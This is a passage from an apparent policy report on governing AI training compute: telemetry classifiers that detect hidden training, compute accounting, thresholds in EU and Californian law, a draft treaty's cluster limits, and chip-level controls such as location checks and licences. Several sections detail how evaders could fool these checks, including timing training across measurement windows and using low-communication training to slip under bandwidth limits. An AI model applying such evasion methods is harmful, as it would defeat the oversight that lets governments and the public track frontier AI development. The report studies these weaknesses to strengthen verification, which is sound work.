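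The best test so far gives encouraging results on a small scale. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine measurements every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, from nine models of Nvidia GPU. They ran over 1,400 jobs, including training, chatbots answering prompts, scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining, and used the measurements to train a program that labels a job as training or not. It was right 98.2% of the time, catching 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.1% of other work. An operator can trade one kind of error for the other by changing the confidence level required to label a job as training.

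Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to fool the program and retraining it on each new trick. They slowed chips down, mixed training with other work and imitated cryptocurrency mining. To test the program fairly, they left out each family of tricks in turn, trained it on the rest and measured how often it recognised the omitted family.

| Disguise the program had not seen | Share detected |
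|---|---|
| Changing how heavily the chip works | 59–100% |
| Reducing memory use or imitating other work | 80–100% |
| Mixing training into ordinary use of a model | 87–100% |
| Spreading training over several GPUs | about 100% |
| Exploiting knowledge of the program's internal rules | 43–87% |

In one of the attacks based on inside knowledge, the evader trained for four seconds at a time across the boundary between two measurement windows, so training never filled most of either window. Such attacks got past the existing program up to 94% of the time until Rahman and Tajdari retrained it. These attacks also slow training, so an evader using them on a large run would need many more chips.

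The result for several GPUs matters most for large runs, but the largest test used one server with eight GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari did not test a run split between sites. Within each site, a low-communication run does the same calculations as ordinary training, so the program should probably recognise each part as training. Its output would not show that the parts belong to one run or how much compute they have used in total.

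The readings also have to be genuine. A cloud company can take them from its own machines, so a customer has little chance to falsify them. A developer that owns its data centre could report false readings unless the chips protected them from tampering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* was more pessimistic, probably because it assumed that a well-resourced state was trying to cheat. Rahman and Tajdari's results make classification look practical for rented chips, but for chips that a developer owns it would still depend on hardware security.

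### Matching declared work to a register of chips

Customer checks don't help with a company that trains on its own chips, because there is no customer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes compute accounting for that case. The owner declares all the work its chips have done, and an inspector checks that the declared work adds up to nearly all the chip-hours available. If too few hours are left over for a prohibited run, the inspector does not need to know how they were used.

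The paper describes three ways to do the sum. The inspector could assume that the declared jobs ran efficiently and calculate how many chip-hours they needed. The inspector could also estimate the number of operations from the chips' power draw, allowing for results that developers recalculate during training because storing them would be slower. A third method is to compare the pattern of power and data traffic over time with the pattern that the declared jobs should produce.

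Estimating utilisation is the main difficulty, since it ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work and the hardware. Weather can also affect it, and Meta found that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s declares a 100-day run of 3.5×10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the run accounts for every chip-hour. But if the developer secretly achieved 50%, it would finish the declared work in four-fifths of the time and have 48 million chip-hours left, enough for another 8.6×10^25 FLOP. An inspector who assumed 50% would detect those spare chip-hours, but would also accuse an honest developer running at 40% of hiding a fifth of its compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* favours assuming the higher figure and helping honest developers reach it.

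The inspector also needs evidence that the declared jobs are real. One method is to rerun random parts of the training on computers that both sides trust, compare the results, and run further tests for faked records. Neither the trusted computers nor suitable sensors exist yet. Precise measurement might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors, while one per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to build and install dedicated hardware.

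Small accounting errors matter more when a run is split, because the unexplained chip-hours at many sites add up. A 100-day frontier run needs 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or 7.6% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If accounting explained 95% of chip-hours at every site, the remaining 5% would be too little for such a run. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need only 0.2% of the stock, and no method is nearly that precise. Compute accounting could therefore plausibly rule out a secret frontier run, but not a secret run at a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP. An evader would still have to combine small amounts of chip time from many sites, which would be slow and involve a lot of people.

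It also depends on a nearly complete register of chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* assumes that governments would first locate and track a very large share of existing AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a register limited to them would probably miss most of it. A list of owners also wouldn't show how much compute each developer uses, because some rely mainly on rented chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI notes that SpaceX now rents capacity to Google as well as Anthropic. Governments would need to record tenants as well as owners, and update the register whenever a lease changed.

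### What to count as training

When a model generates attempts for reinforcement learning or writes artificial training data for another model, chips run it in much the same way as when it answers customers. Training is therefore a less distinct activity than assumed so far.

The formula 6 × parameters × tokens leaves out the compute used to generate training text. The 6 consists of about 2 operations per parameter to run a token through the model and 4 to work backwards and calculate the changes. Generating a token takes only the first 2. If a developer trains a model on text written by another model of the same size and keeps all of it, generation adds a third to the compute. If the developer keeps one token in ten, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for each token kept, over three times as much as training on that token.

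Whether a run passes a threshold can depend on how a regulator counts the compute used for generation. Suppose a developer spends 8×10^25 FLOP on pretraining and 10^25 on updates during reinforcement learning. At INTELLECT-2's ratio of 4:1, generating the attempts would take another 4×10^25. The total is 9×10^25 FLOP without generation and 1.3×10^26 with it, so the run would pass a threshold of 10^26 only if generation is counted.

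Better classification would not settle this. A program like Rahman and Tajdari's should label a machine that only generates attempts as not training, and that would correctly describe the machine. To count its work towards a run, somebody has to know where the generated text went. The developer knows, and an inspector could trace it through declared data and code, but a cloud company looking at power readings could not. If a developer generated the attempts on chips rented from one company and ran the updates at another, neither company would have reason to think the generation was part of training. Ansari adds that the two kinds of work may become harder to tell apart as their designs converge.

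These ambiguous uses take up a large part of developers' compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI gives $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for serving users, which is about 40% of the two combined. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that inference takes 44% of OpenAI's compute. These figures don't separate pretraining from reinforcement learning. The closest available figure is the 10–20% for all post-training that Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025, citing unnamed industry observers.

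Chip-hours on a customer's bill are therefore a poor measure of the compute used to train a single model. Egan and Heim expected total use during development to be two to four times the compute of the training run itself, and for OpenAI in 2024 the ratio was about ten. The same percentage error in dividing the total also covers more compute as budgets grow. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. At $3.50 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, that would buy 2×10^28 FLOP, so assigning 0.5% of it to the wrong category would hide a training run of 10^26 FLOP or count one that never happened.

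Ball objects that training thresholds miss the compute a model uses to reason while answering, and that objection applies here too. *Beyond Training* says this compute is sometimes comparable to that of a small training run. It also reports a growing view among researchers that training thresholds are useful for a first screening but not enough on their own.

A regulator could add up all the compute a developer controls, owned or rented, without separating training from use. Moving work between sites or relabelling training as inference would not change the total. Cloud bills and a chip register could supply most of the figures, if the regulator could trace ownership through subsidiaries and shell companies. But because the total covers a whole company, it would put a popular chatbot service in the same class as a developer training a new model. Only the developer's own records, checked by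 an inspector, would show how much of the compute went into any one model.

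## How reporting and licensing rules treat spread-out compute

Existing laws mostly rely on developers to add up their own compute. In April 2026, Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on companies' self-reported figures and had no independent technical way to check them. A developer that splits a run between sites still knows the total, but the split can change which duties apply, depending on whether a rule covers models, clusters or developers.

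| Rule | Test | Does splitting a run between sites matter? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | No | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP; more duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | No | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with a further test of the developer's size | No | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
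| US Executive Order 14110 | Run of more than 10^26 FLOP, or cluster faster than 10^20 FLOP per second | Only for the cluster test | Revoked in January 2025 |

### Rules on models and runs

The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to a general-purpose model when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then has to assess and reduce the risks it poses and report serious incidents. The threshold was unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The law applies to models on the European market, wherever the chips that trained them are.

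Under European Commission (2025) guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate training data that is not public, even data they later throw away, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. Developers can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger model whose outputs they use to teach a smaller one (distillation).

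These guidelines suit spread-out training quite well. If the number of chips changes during a run, as in Google's Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, the developer can calculate the compute for each period and add the results. A developer that trains several models separately and merges them has to count the compute used to train all of them. Seferis and Fist's traffic test would miss this case. A developer that starts from someone else's model, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-2, has to include the compute used to train the original.

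The developer must judge its estimate to be accurate to within 30%. It could therefore report 9.5×10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.2×10^25, which is over the threshold. An estimate within that margin is still far more accurate than outsiders' estimates. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, discusses the need for standard methods, since compute is hard to estimate for models with complex designs.

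California also counts compute used after the original training run, for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It is not entirely clear whether this includes the compute used to generate attempts, without which the run in the earlier example would not pass 10^26 FLOP. It seems natural to count that compute as part of reinforcement learning, but the EU guidelines are clearer on this point.

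SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained or started training such a model (Mayer Brown, 2025). Developers must publish safety information and report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law focuses on catastrophes, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as events that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

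No decentralised run has come near these thresholds. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the compute that would bring it under the EU's strictest duties. It did exceed 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's rough minimum for a general-purpose model. Lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data, apply above that level. Covenant AI, which organised the run, could carry out those duties. If a network had no owner, the authorities would first have to decide who the developer was.

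### Rules on clusters

Executive Order 14110 had separate reporting tests for training runs and computing clusters. A company had to report a cluster if its machines were in one data centre, had links of over 100 gigabits per second and could together perform 10^20 operations per second. That speed takes about 100,000 H100s. A developer with 145,000 H100s at one site would have had to report the cluster, but not if it had split them evenly over ten sites, because each site would have reached about a seventh of the threshold. The developer would still have had to report a run the size of Grok 4's, because the test for runs was 10^26 FLOP in total.

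In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly and raised the bandwidth test to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order. A higher bandwidth test covers fewer clusters, and low-communication training makes bandwidth a poor guide to which chips are working together.

Ansari considers the order a useful precedent because it showed that governments can run a compute-based reporting system, though nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company tried to deceive. His survey mentions no federal replacement. The US export rule of November 2026 adds up the chips in linked data centres, which avoids the order's weakness, but it covers only computing power for companies from China and other embargoed countries.

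### Rules on developers

Some of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't avoid them by dividing its data centres among subsidiaries. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers raised the limit from $100 million in an earlier version of the bill to meet opponents' concerns, and also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counts only three models that met both the revenue and the compute test.

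A revenue test works poorly for a new company that has raised billions of dollars but sells little. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a test based on spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, which would cover that company before it released a product. Both tests work wherever the chips are, but would miss a network with no owner.

### No licence for a training run

No government appears to require a licence for a training run. In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will, but it can continue training. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, test a model and order a company to withdraw it. California and New York require developers to publish information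 and submit reports. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release only if the developer agrees. China requires some public AI services to register before release, but not before training.

US export licences come closest to a licence for training. The government can refuse to let a foreign developer buy or rent the chips it needs. But the licence covers the chips, not a particular training run, and American companies training in the US don't need one.

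### A draft treaty with much lower limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from MIRI, proposes a licensing system under a draft treaty. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans at every mental task until they can do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

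| Training compute | Rule in the draft treaty | Earlier examples in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Orion-100B |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | INTELLECT-1, Pluralis-8B, Consilience 40B, Covenant-72B |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, Grok 4 |

The treaty would set a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that existed before it. The coalition could make exceptions, for example for self-driving cars and medical technology. The general limit of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and the treaty would ban runs above it rather than require developers to report them. DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3×10^24 FLOP, would have exceeded it. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous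 model.

For a run that needs approval, the developer would hand over its code, its training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would check that the run used only techniques from an approved list. Both would have to agree in writing before training began, and the coalition's technical staff could pause the run if the model developed worrying abilities. The rules are written for a single training site, so negotiators would have to decide whether a run over ten sites needed inspectors at each.

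The treaty would also require anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a facility that the government had declared to the coalition. A single NVL72 rack is well over this limit. Within 120 days, each country would submit a register of these clusters, listing the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days and get approval before moving any chips.

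Scher and colleagues chose the size of 16 to fit the limits on training. They calculate that 16 H100s running efficiently would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Very few individuals own that much hardware, so hobbyists would be unlikely to break the rule by accident.

Chips would count as one cluster if they met any of three conditions:

- They are in the same place.
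- The links between their servers have a combined bandwidth of more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than almost any home connection.
- They are networked to work on the same job.

The last condition has no minimum speed or maximum distance, so ten sites working on one run would legally be one cluster. The draft would also bar a country from spreading its chips over so many places that inspectors could not monitor them, and would require the country to move them into fewer facilities if the coalition asked.

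These rules would be harder to enforce than to write. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (May 2026), Robi Rahman of MIRI concluded that distributed training weakens rules that depend on cluster size.

MIRI had already changed the treaty's definition in April. A cluster now also counts if its AI chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s, even if they are slower than 16 H100s. MIRI writes that the change closes the loophole. It estimates that a secret frontier-scale run would cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites, each of which someone might discover. These estimates come from a simulation that extends published results to untested sizes, so they are as uncertain as the predictions for thousands of DiLoCo replicas. The higher cost might stop a company, but a determined state could pay it, so the treaty would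 still depend on other ways of finding hidden chips.

The draft also restricts research into distributed training that would let developers build superintelligence outside monitored facilities. This could affect research with ordinary commercial aims, such as Google's work on Decoupled DiLoCo.

### Finding chips that nobody has declared

A chip register is only useful if it is nearly complete. Scher and colleagues would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory declarations and interviews with people who build data centres, and would track new chips from the factory to where they are installed. Governments have strong powers to do this with private companies on their own territory, but small clusters would still be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think sites of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to locate, are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below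 100, yet their own limit is far below 100 chips.

A state that wanted to hide chips would be a harder problem, because it controls the police and officials who compile the register. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government might deliberately undermine its own search, and that other countries would need further assurance.

Whistleblowers could provide some evidence of violations. The draft treaty would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and their families from retaliation, void confidentiality agreements that stop them from reporting violations, and offer them asylum. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only certain employees of frontier developers. MIRI adds that technicians would have to visit every site in a hidden network, and that nobody could guarantee they would all stay silent. This argument is strongest against a private company, because its staff can go to their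 own government, while a state could pick loyal staff and threaten their relatives. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but rates their effectiveness as unclear because it depends on how many people take part and how loyal they are.

The same paper proposes interviewing staff, which works only if the staff can't lie convincingly. It also recommends using national intelligence agencies, which can investigate another country without its consent. But other governments may struggle to verify the agencies' findings, and the target country is likely to see their work as hostile.

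Short-notice inspections would let the coalition check a suspicious site directly. Under the draft treaty, a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a request. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the coalition changed the limit. At that rate, checking all 5,000 false alarms from the earlier satellite search example would take 250 years, so inspectors would need good leads from whistleblowers, chip records or intelligence.

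The voting rule is a more serious weakness. The coalition's Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, must agree to every inspection. As drafted, either country could block an inspection of its own sites, although the treaty exists mainly to reassure each about the other. A refusal would look suspicious but would not prove a violation. The rule matters less for a private company, because its own government could search it under domestic law as often as the courts allowed.

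*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* also recommends forensic accounting, in which auditors look for payments a company can't explain. A company that secretly bought chips, electricity and space would leave records with its banks and suppliers and in its own accounts. But a state could pay from a secret budget and refuse to open its books, so audits would probably reveal little about a government project.

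MIRI concludes that these measures together make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep a large distributed run secret. That is plausible for a private company in a country that enforces the treaty. The conclusion is much weaker for a state, because most of the measures rely on the state's cooperation or on people who live under its control, and nobody has tried them together.

### Obsolete limits or a first filter

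Ball argues that any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. In Hyperdimensional, he wrote that SB 1047 would probably not have covered OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, although California's lawmakers had designed the bill for the next generation of frontier models. Later versions of the bill added a test of $100 million in training costs, which would have raised the compute threshold as compute got cheaper. This would have exempted small companies, but also more capable models.

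The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP already misses some models that were close to the frontier in 2025. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10^24. Meanwhile, the largest runs have grown, and Grok 4 used 50 times the threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. The Commission can change it, but the law has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

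Defenders of thresholds reply that compute only needs to identify the models that deserve a closer look. The EU's rule works this way. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer above the threshold can argue that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a capable model that is below the threshold. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists alternatives including benchmark scores, revenue and the number of users. Regulators can't use any of these until a model exists, and usually not until people are using it, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training starts.

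This reply is convincing for reporting laws. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and can object. A capable model below the threshold is a bigger risk, because the Commission can designate it only after learning about it. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the state legislature acknowledged that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks that require further laws.

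The reply does not work for the draft treaty, where the threshold decides what is allowed and nobody examines runs below the lowest limit. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year and fewer than 2 after two to keep the same protection. The rule would soon cover ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor these and think nobody should. They would therefore restrict research that makes training more efficient, and let the head of the coalition's technical body tighten the limits immediately, for up to 30 days, if waiting would be dangerous. Unless that research is effectively restricted, the treaty's limits would become outdated faster than the chip register could adapt.

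## Controls built into chips and their networks

Registers, declarations and inspections all depend on outsiders finding out what the chips in a data centre are doing. A hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into a chip or its network equipment, would directly report or limit how chips are used. Ansari rates proposed mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative.

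| Mechanism | What it does | Readiness | Does it matter how far apart the chips are? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnect limit | Slows data that leaves an approved group of chips | Speculative in chips, near-term in outside equipment | Yes |
| Location check | Shows roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software | No |
| Operating licence | Stops or slows a chip unless someone renews its permission | Requires research | No |
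| Signed usage record | Counts a chip's operations | Requires research | Only for linking the parts of a run |
| Flexible hardware guarantee | Enforces rules that can change after the sale | Requires research | Only for linking the parts of a run |

### Limits on links between chips

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed the "fixed set" in 2024. A chip would exchange data at full speed only with approved chips in its own group, or pod, and much more slowly with all others. Ansari traces one suggested limit, 1 gigabyte per second outside the pod, to a request for comment by the Bureau of Industry and Security. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between chips. This could cap the number of chips that work together, let an owner prove which chips are connected, and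 make the model harder to steal. No existing chip has a built-in limit on traffic outside its pod.

A regulator could instead put the limit in the network switches between pods. Ansari considers equipment outside the chip more practical, and it would also work with chips that companies already own. Inspectors would have to verify the switches and check that no cables bypass them.

Such a limit could slow ordinary training enormously. Take a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP on racks of 72 chips, with a full copy of a 900-billion-parameter model in each rack. With batches of 63 million tokens, each step takes about 30 seconds. After every step, each rack has to exchange two 16-bit numbers per parameter. If the whole rack shares 1 gigabyte, or 8 gigabits, per second, that takes:

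2 × 900×10^9 × 16 bits / (8×10^9 bits per second) = 3,600 seconds

Training would be about 120 times slower. But if the rule gave every chip its own allowance of 1 gigabyte per second, the 72 chips could share the work and finish the exchange in 50 seconds, and training would be less than three times slower.

DiLoCo gets around even the stricter version of the limit. If the racks merge their changes every 500 steps and send 4 bits per number, they exchange data for 15 minutes after every four hours of training, which lengthens the run by 6%. The loss of quality from training many copies of the model adds more time. With chips 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the run needs about 160 racks, each with its own copy. At the rate Epoch AI extrapolated from small experiments, making up for the loss would take about 2.7 times as much compute as ordinary training. Under the limit, a 100-day run would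 then take a little over nine months with DiLoCo, compared with 33 years with ordinary training.

A rack that only generates attempts for reinforcement learning would be affected less, because it could download a new copy of the model, at 8 bits per parameter, in 15 minutes.

Tightening the limit enough to stop low-communication training would also hurt other users. To slow the DiLoCo run a hundredfold, a regulator would have to limit each rack to about 5 megabits per second, less than many home connections. A cloud company would then need 17 days to copy a finished model of the same size onto a rack before serving customers with it. Smaller pods would also cause problems, because the finished model fills 12 H100s at 8 bits per parameter. A pod of 8 could not hold it, so the company would have to run it over the slow links. Scientific simulations that use many chips would also slow down.

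Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training without hindering legitimate work. These calculations suggest that no limit would do both if a developer can accept a training run several times longer. A fixed set would still be useful against developers who are in a hurry, as frontier companies usually are.

### Location checks by signal delay

A location check on one chip does not depend on its links to other chips. It uses the time a signal takes to travel:

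1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the time since it sent the number.
4. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, the time gives a maximum distance.

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 5 milliseconds after contacting it, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 km there and back. The chip is therefore within 750 km of the server and can't be in mainland China. Its owner could not make a reply arrive early. A late reply proves little, because the chip may have moved, its owner may have delayed the reply, or its connection may be slow.

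*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the US think tank IAPS, found that software alone could verify a chip's location at fairly low cost. IAPS says the method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to enforce export controls. Ansari cites an estimate from the same research that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has a protected area that could hold the key a chip uses to answer the servers. The check depends on that protection, because a smuggler who extracted the key could answer from a computer near the server while the chip ran somewhere else.

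Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared signal delay with in-person, postal and video inspections, inventory software, GPS and guesses based on a chip's network connections. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only signal delay and in-person inspections met all four criteria. In the team's simulations of over 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. Feldgoise still thinks inspections are a useful supplement, especially for following up an alert, and says that signal delay has serious limitations.

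Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that a location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company's customers or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. The feasibility claim looks too strong given CSET's findings, but the point about context is right. A government could use location checks to confirm that ten sites hold the chips their owner declared and to keep a chip register up to date, but not to find out whether the sites were training one model.

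### Operating licences

Under *offline licensing*, a chip works at full speed only while it has a valid licence, which its owner has to renew. The owner can load the licence from a file, so the chip needs no permanent connection to the licensing authority. In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, a chip whose licence expires drops to 1% of its normal performance, so a 100-day run would take 27 years. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so the basic idea can work commercially, though those customers have less reason to attack the lock than a government would.

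James Petrie, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, has designed a circuit for a stricter version. Thousands of small security blocks spread over the chip would each control an essential part of its logic. Each block generates a random number, and the authority signs that number to issue a licence, so nobody can reuse an old one. The licence adds to an allowance of operations, which falls as the chip computes. When the allowance reaches zero, the block disables the logic it controls and the chip stops working. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

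An allowance also sets an upper limit on compute. At 40% utilisation, an allowance of 10^21 operations would last an H100 about 29 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use up 100,000 such allowances, whether the chips were in one building or ten. But like a cloud bill, the number of allowances issued would not show whether the chips were training a model or serving customers. To stop a particular run, the authority would have to know which chips were working on it or cut off all the developer's chips.

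### Usage records and guarantee processors

The H100 has counters for operations, memory use, power and traffic on its links. A chip could sign these figures with its secret key and send them to a regulator. Ansari thinks this is the cheapest way to build a meter but the weakest against a determined owner, because engineers designed the counters for debugging, and software can access them. It may be good enough for cloud companies that have no reason to cheat.

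Counting operations is no harder at ten sites than at one, but someone still has to decide which counts to add together. To help with this, one proposal would have the chip's built-in software regularly save a snapshot of the model and calculate its hash, a short code that changes completely if any part of the model changes. Inspectors could later collect the hashes from a sample of chips. With ordinary DiLoCo, snapshots taken just after the sites merge their copies would have the same hash at every site, which would be strong evidence of a single run. However, a developer could make tiny random changes to each copy to get different hashes, and copies in Streaming DiLoCo already differ slightly. In either case, inspectors would have to compare the models directly or rerun part of the training.

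A *flexible hardware guarantee*, or FlexHEG, would handle more complicated rules. A second processor in a sealed case would sit between the AI chip and everything it connects to, and would check the chip's instructions and data against the current rules. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its keys or burn out fuses and disable the chip. The device could certify how much compute a model had used, which data the developer had trained it on, or whether the chip had avoided a banned operation.

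FlexHEG is also supposed to avoid counting the same compute twice when a training run is split. Suppose two sites start from a model trained with 4×10^25 FLOP, each adds 10^25, and the developer merges the results. Adding the two totals would give 10^26, although training the merged model took only 6×10^25. A signed history attached to each copy would show that the first 4×10^25 were shared. But if the developer trained the model for a while on chips without a guarantee processor, that part of its history would be missing. A rule could bar models with no history, but then continuing to train an existing open model would require an exception.

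Petrie and colleagues, who proposed FlexHEG, are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years. Ansari notes that no published work has measured how much the second processor would slow the chip. Barnett and colleagues rated the readiness of on-chip mechanisms in general as low because they found no working prototypes.

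### Owners and governments that want to defeat the controls

An owner has the chip in its own building and can spend years attacking it. Such designs are hard to keep secure. Researchers repeatedly broke into Intel's SGX, a protected area on ordinary processors, by measuring side effects of its calculations or tampering with its voltage. Ansari argues that the aim should be to make tampering evident rather than impossible, as nuclear inspectors do with their seals. If 1% of the chips in a cluster had broken seals, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the sample has to cover every site, so more sites mean more travel and more places where an owner can refuse entry. The sample would also miss any undeclared site.

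The controls could also create new security risks. Anyone who stole an authority's signing key could license smuggled chips. An intruder who blocked renewals might shut down a whole country's data centres. Some designs build the authority's public key permanently into the circuit, so the owner would have to replace the chip if that key or its encryption method failed.

A mechanism's effect on privacy depends on what it reports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says signal-delay checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. That is plausible for a check that locates a chip only to within several hundred kilometres. But a detailed usage record could reveal when a company is training models and how large they are. O'Gara and colleagues list protecting such secrets as an unsolved problem.

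Developers could also evade the controls by using chips that lack them. Huawei has no reason to build an American licence into its chips, and Pluralis has trained models on gaming hardware. O'Gara and colleagues report that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule covering only those chips would not affect almost all other chip users. Evaders could still use the chips the rule doesn't cover, though so far only for small training runs.

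Foreign buyers may also prefer chips that the US government can't switch off. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether built-in controls would damage trust in American technology. O'Gara and colleagues think they might help exports, because a government that can check where chips are has less reason to ban sales to whole regions. This seems reasonable for location checks but less convincing for an off-switch, which gives the government that controls it power over any country that comes to depend on the chips.

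Petrie and colleagues suggest sharing that power by requiring several governments to approve a licence. This works better with many governments than with two. If the United States and China both had to approve, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing, but if one approval were enough, each could license itself. Each would also have to trust that the other had not hidden a flaw in the design. Publishing the security processor's design would help, but engineers would still have to check that the manufactured chip matched it.

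### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

American policy in late 2026 focuses on where chips are located. Nvidia's chief executive said in the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the company had deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone. Huang also told the senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

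Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their own chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the software outside the United States. The software can track chips for US government audits. Nvidia has not explained publicly how well the software resists an owner who wants to deceive it, and CSET found that inventory tools in general are not secure enough.

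The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some kind of check on advanced chips sold abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip. The department could choose periodic audits instead of signal-delay checks. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move the evidence first. This criticism of the wording is fair, though the department could still order surprise visits.

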